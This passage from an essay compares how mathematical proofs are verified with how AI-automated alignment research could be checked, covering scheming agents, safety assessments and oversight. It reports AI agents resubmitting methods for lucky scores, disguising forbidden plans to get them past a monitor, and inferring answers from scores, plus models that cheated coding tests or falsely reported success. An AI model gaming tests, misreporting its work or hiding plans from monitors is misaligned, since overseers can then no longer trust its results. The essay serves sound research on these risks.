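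De Toffoli and Duede also describe the usual explanation of why an ordinary proof can establish a theorem despite its gaps, which is that someone could in principle fill them in and produce a formal proof. If that explanation is right, it would be odd for the formal proof to establish less. Hardly anybody disputes that mathematicians also want to understand the theorem. Aaronson writes that they will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can understand, though formal proof may be the only feasible way to keep up with AI-written mathematics.

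Even when a proof has both an exposition and code, the two may not match, as Avigad and colleagues found with much of OpenAI's October release. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean proof released alongside it, and found that they do not correspond. An AI system that has to produce Lean code from a written proof succeeds when the code compiles, whether or not it follows the original argument. If the written argument has a gap, the system may prove the theorem in a different way, which leaves the gap in the paper.

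Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No program can therefore translate every text faithfully, but this doesn't stop a mathematician from settling what one particular theorem means. The code for the Riemann hypothesis could not have misrepresented a written proof, because there was none.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also gave people nothing to learn from. Mathematicians knew within a day that the theorem was true, but they had not begun to find out why, and Aaronson expects that to take years. By contrast, number theorists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for thirty years when Anthropic's agents formalized it. Buzzard is still going ahead with his own project. He has £1 million over five years, partly to build a document in which people can explore the modern proof,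 and he doubts that Anthropic will do that.

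## Whether the precedents carry over to alignment research

The volunteers who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day started from a formal statement that experts had already vetted. Alignment researchers have no such statement because they have no agreed formal definition of a safe AI system. AI companies nevertheless plan to give much of alignment research to AI, and people will then have to decide which results to believe.

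### Handing the research to AI

The main reason for automating alignment research is speed. AI models already contribute to the development of their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the question of whether they can also speed up alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers it a recipe for disaster if AI greatly accelerates AI development while safety work still depends on a few slow humans. He proposes aiming first for AI that can do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. That AI would then help people work out how to safely build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person.

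*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how automated alignment research might proceed. Developers first establish that an AI system, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Agent 0 and human researchers then work out how to align a more capable Agent 1. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, in which they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on, with humans doing less of the work each time.

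The plan works only if every assessment is right. If each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, there would be an 18% chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations, and a scheming agent could then sabotage the research on its successors. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessments could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

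### Scores, experiments and arguments

Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of domain by how people evaluate the work:

- In "number go up" domains, they look at whether a score improved. An alignment example is making a model less sycophantic, so that it gives in less often to users' mistaken beliefs.
- In normal science, which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, they use experiments or formal methods. An alignment example is the discovery in 2025 that language models trained on insecure computer code become misaligned more generally. Other researchers can repeat the training and test rival explanations.
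- In conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue about it, as in philosophy. An alignment example is judging whether a strategy for controlling some future system would succeed, before anyone has built such a system.

The category a piece of work belongs to depends on which checks are available, regardless of how abstract the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because it made testable predictions.

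Carlsmith thinks people have evaluated normal science fairly well and conceptual research poorly. He is a little generous to normal science, since about half of the published findings tested in the large replication projects did not replicate. But alignment experiments are unusually quick to repeat. A replication in cancer biology took almost four years on average, whereas many experiments on small AI models take hours. Other researchers should therefore be able to catch flukes and selective reporting quickly, provided someone reruns the experiments. Rerunning an experiment won't reveal that it measured the wrong thing, however, just as repeating a psychology study won't reveal that its questionnaire is faulty.

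It therefore matters how much of the work is conceptual. If half of it had to proceed at human speed, instantly automating the other half would only double the overall pace. Carlsmith expects that safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researchers mostly through experiments, and that these systems can then run many more experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual research.

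### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that even the experimental part is so easy to check, because it involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack a clear test of success and which people systematically misjudge. Recognising a bus in a photograph is not such a task, because people do it reliably even if they can't write down a rule. Bowkis and colleagues think every overall safety assessment involves at least two hard-to-supervise tasks.

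One difficulty in alignment research is deciding what the experiments imply. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately trained to have a flaw. They then have to judge how much they can learn about the real system from these. Small decisions, such as which behaviours to look for or how to read an ambiguous transcript, also affect their conclusions.

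Treating studies as independent when they share an assumption can make an assessment far too confident, even if every study is sound given that assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new agent is scheming, and ten studies all find that it isn't. Each study would always clear an honest agent and would clear a scheming one 20% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about one in 88 million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every study would clear a scheming agent. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about one in 91, nearly a million times higher.

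Human researchers would face both problems too. As evidence that scientists' judgment is unreliable, Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. This long error was tolerable because later work corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

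### Four reasons to expect worse errors

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors in AI-written alignment research may be harder to catch than those in human research. The historical record supports some of them better than others.

Their first reason is optimisation pressure. Developers reward AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people miss. Suppose a system produces 1,000 flawed results, 750 with obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 250 with subtle flaws, which they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch 700 and miss 300. If training eliminates 600 of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones, the reviewers catch 160 and miss 240. They now find less than a quarter as many errors, which looks like great progress, but the number they miss has fallen by only a fifth.

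The replication crisis is a good precedent for work shaped to get past reviewers. Journals preferred significant results, so they published exaggerated effects, and referees could not detect the exaggeration from the papers. There is also direct evidence from AI. People accepted more wrong answers from models that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had trained to win approval. Bowkis and colleagues note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The classification of finite simple groups is a weaker precedent because nobody shaped Walter's false step to get past a referee. That step still lasted forty years, so honest errors can be just as hard to find.

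AI systems may also make alien mistakes, which a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model. However, First Proof's referees caught mistakes of this general kind, such as citations of theorems that did not exist, and people can learn to check citations. Ordinary human mistakes can also be hard to spot. Kempe's error in his four-colour proof went unnoticed for eleven years.

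A third worry is that AI may produce arguments that no person can evaluate, perhaps because they use concepts foreign to human thought. Mochizuki's theory is the closest human precedent, and experts failed to settle whether it was correct despite years of explanation from its supporters. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was at least as hard to follow, but people could trust it because Lean had checked it against an agreed statement. These precedents therefore support the worry mainly for arguments without a formal proof. They also suggest a safe response, which is not to accept the argument. Most mathematicians did that with Mochizuki's proof and lost little by waiting, but an AI company deciding whether to release a product may be less patient.

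AI researchers that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Together, the six AI models that reviewed papers with planted errors missed many more of the errors than six independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have. Human errors are correlated too. Many group theorists, for example, assumed that the quasithin case was finished. The record therefore shows that correlated errors are a serious problem, but not that AI systems' errors are more correlated than people's. To compare them, someone would have to give the same flawed papers to a group of AI systems and a group of people.

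In a longer version of the list, Bowkis and colleagues also mention the volume of AI research, which pressures reviewers to hurry. OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results in one day is an obvious example.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

One way to avoid these problems is to give AI only alignment tasks that have a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this at Anthropic with ten kinds of bad behaviour that have public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They chose these tasks because benchmarks can measure success, human researchers' time currently limits progress, and the tasks seemed comparatively safe to automate. In the original version from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective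 benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version has a more cautious title and no longer calls the benchmarks objective.

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the failure out of a small open model, and described its method in a short paper before seeing any results, much as in preregistration. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

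The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. If a model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect, and training raises it to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark therefore scores zero overall.

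| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it has reason to think false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
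| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

The improvements held up fairly well on new tests. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool that uses an AI model to invent scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalize.

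Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But according to their appendix, instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The check usually missed such losses because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

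The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs, according to Anthropic. This comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues largely acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception was only about 20%. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the same budget would cover many more attempts by agents.

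Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the 39 produced a winning method. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which is very similar to selective reporting by human scientists. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The true number could be higher, because Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not reveal them.

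In a further test, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to improve the score on Petri, which also produced these figures. Petri was a more independent test in the main experiment, where the agents were optimizing other benchmarks.

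An earlier study at Anthropic shows how much a good score can hide. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

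One of the agents' leading ideas carried over to both mathematics and coding, but another worked in mathematics and failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one top-performing idea on a production model, it gave no significant improvement. The agents also found ways to cheat that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see the overall score, so they worked out the correct answers by changing one at a time and checking whether the score rose. These failures were easy to find because Wen and colleagues had correct answers to compare with, and would have been much harder to find in a task without them.

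### Where the comparison breaks down

A benchmark can partly substitute for a formal statement, but it is a much weaker guide to what people want. A group theorist can compare a formal definition of the Monster with decades of knowledge about that group. Nobody has a superintelligent system that is known to be aligned, so researchers can't check whether a test of alignment gives the right answer for one. A flawed test, like a loose definition in Lean, makes success easier and may go unnoticed. The Riemann hypothesis is also safer because its statement predates any proof. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually write the alignment benchmarks too, and any flaw in those would carry over into all the research that relies on them.

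*Automation collapse*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a related difficulty. Suppose an AI system invents a new method for training safe models, and people judge the method only by testing the models it produces. The test results are not enough on their own, because someone still has to explain why passing the tests means that a model is safe. If people write that explanation, they need much the same safety argument as for a human-made method, and if the AI writes it, they have to check the AI's reasoning.

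Errors in alignment research are also likely to lean in a more dangerous direction. Closing the quasithin gap left the list of finite simple groups unchanged because no group was missing. But if developers select research for making a system look safe, its errors will mostly overstate the system's safety, much as published psychology studies mostly overstate effects. Reviewers trained on similar data, or under the same pressure to approve a release, may miss the same errors.

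Alignment research may have a deadline as well. Mathematicians could leave the quasithin gap open for two decades because little depended on when they closed it. A safety assessment is useful only if it is finished before developers deploy the next system. Faster AI research helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see them reliably.

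The biggest difference is what happens if an error goes undetected. Mathematicians repaired the gaps in the classification, and HAWK's designers withdrew it before it was deployed. Carlsmith points out that a failed experiment in AI development also usually wastes some time and money, and the researchers try again. But if a faulty assessment leads a company to deploy a misaligned system that can resist correction, there may be no second attempt. For now, Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so mistakes about them are usually repairable. Such mistakes will become harder to repair as AI systems become more capable.

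### Ways to make the checking work

AI reviewers are the most readily available remedy. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including limited attention and lack of expertise. AI reviewers can read far more than people can, which helps with attention, but they make up for missing expertise only if people can tell which of their objections are right. To be enough, they would also have to catch errors that the AI researchers miss, and keep doing so as the research gets harder.

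Even if reviewers catch 70% of wrong results, 11% of the accepted results could still be wrong. A safety assessment that cited ten of them would then have about a 70% chance of including at least one wrong result, if the errors were independent. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes measuring the detection rate for alignment research itself by giving safety researchers flawed AI work without telling them and counting how many flaws they catch, although its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger exercise, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

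Another approach is to split the work into parts that people can check. Debate between AI systems is one version of this. It belongs to a family of methods called scalable oversight, which let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. Splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which is often true of a proof. But part of a safety assessment might be judging how much people can learn from an experiment on a deliberately flawed model about a different, more capable one, and experts could still disagree about that after any amount of splitting. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI debaters to help them, and experts may be in the same position with superhuman research.

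Someone also has to put the parts back together, which requires knowing how their errors are related. No existing method handles this well. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and that researchers could grade these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have much less to read and fewer connections between studies to track. But if the whole body of research shared a false assumption, a good summary would reproduce it.

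A third reply is that people may not need to check the hardest research. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Joshua Clymer proposes training AI systems on questions where people can grade the reasoning and have few fixed opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. Graders would reward the systems for responding well to evidence and identifying important uncertainties. Developers could then test the systems on events and discoveries missing from their training data. If the systems made better forecasts than people and rediscovered recent results, developers would have some reason to trust them on questions that nobody can grade.

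AI systems can take over alignment research only if their good habits carry over from easy questions to hard ones. Clymer says that the systems must not be seriously misaligned at the start, or become so as their research grows more complex. He argues that they need to be only as honest and careful as the people they would replace. A commenter objected that any system trained not to look misaligned will pass a test for this, whatever its goals. Carlsmith suggests a partial check, in which researchers train a system on the easiest problems, see whether it behaves well on somewhat harder ones that they can still grade, and use the result to predict its behaviour on problems that they can't. He acknowledges that this fails if the system is scheming, because it might behave well only where people can check its work.

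Bowkis and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can measure how well good performance carries over to a task that nobody can grade. They think researchers would need either a theory that predicts how AI systems generalize or a better way to grade the hard tasks directly. Clymer's tests would still be useful, since a system that failed on hard problems with known answers would clearly not be ready. Passing them is weaker evidence than failing them, particularly for conceptual questions, where even experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

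Slowing down AI development would give people more time to use any of these methods. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint and considers it extremely important, although he worries that a long global pause would be hard to achieve. Competing developers would have to accept the delay and spend the time on checking that makes progress. In mathematics, waiting was not enough. The quasithin gap closed only because Aschbacher and Smith did the work, and Corollary 3.12 remains unsettled after fourteen years.
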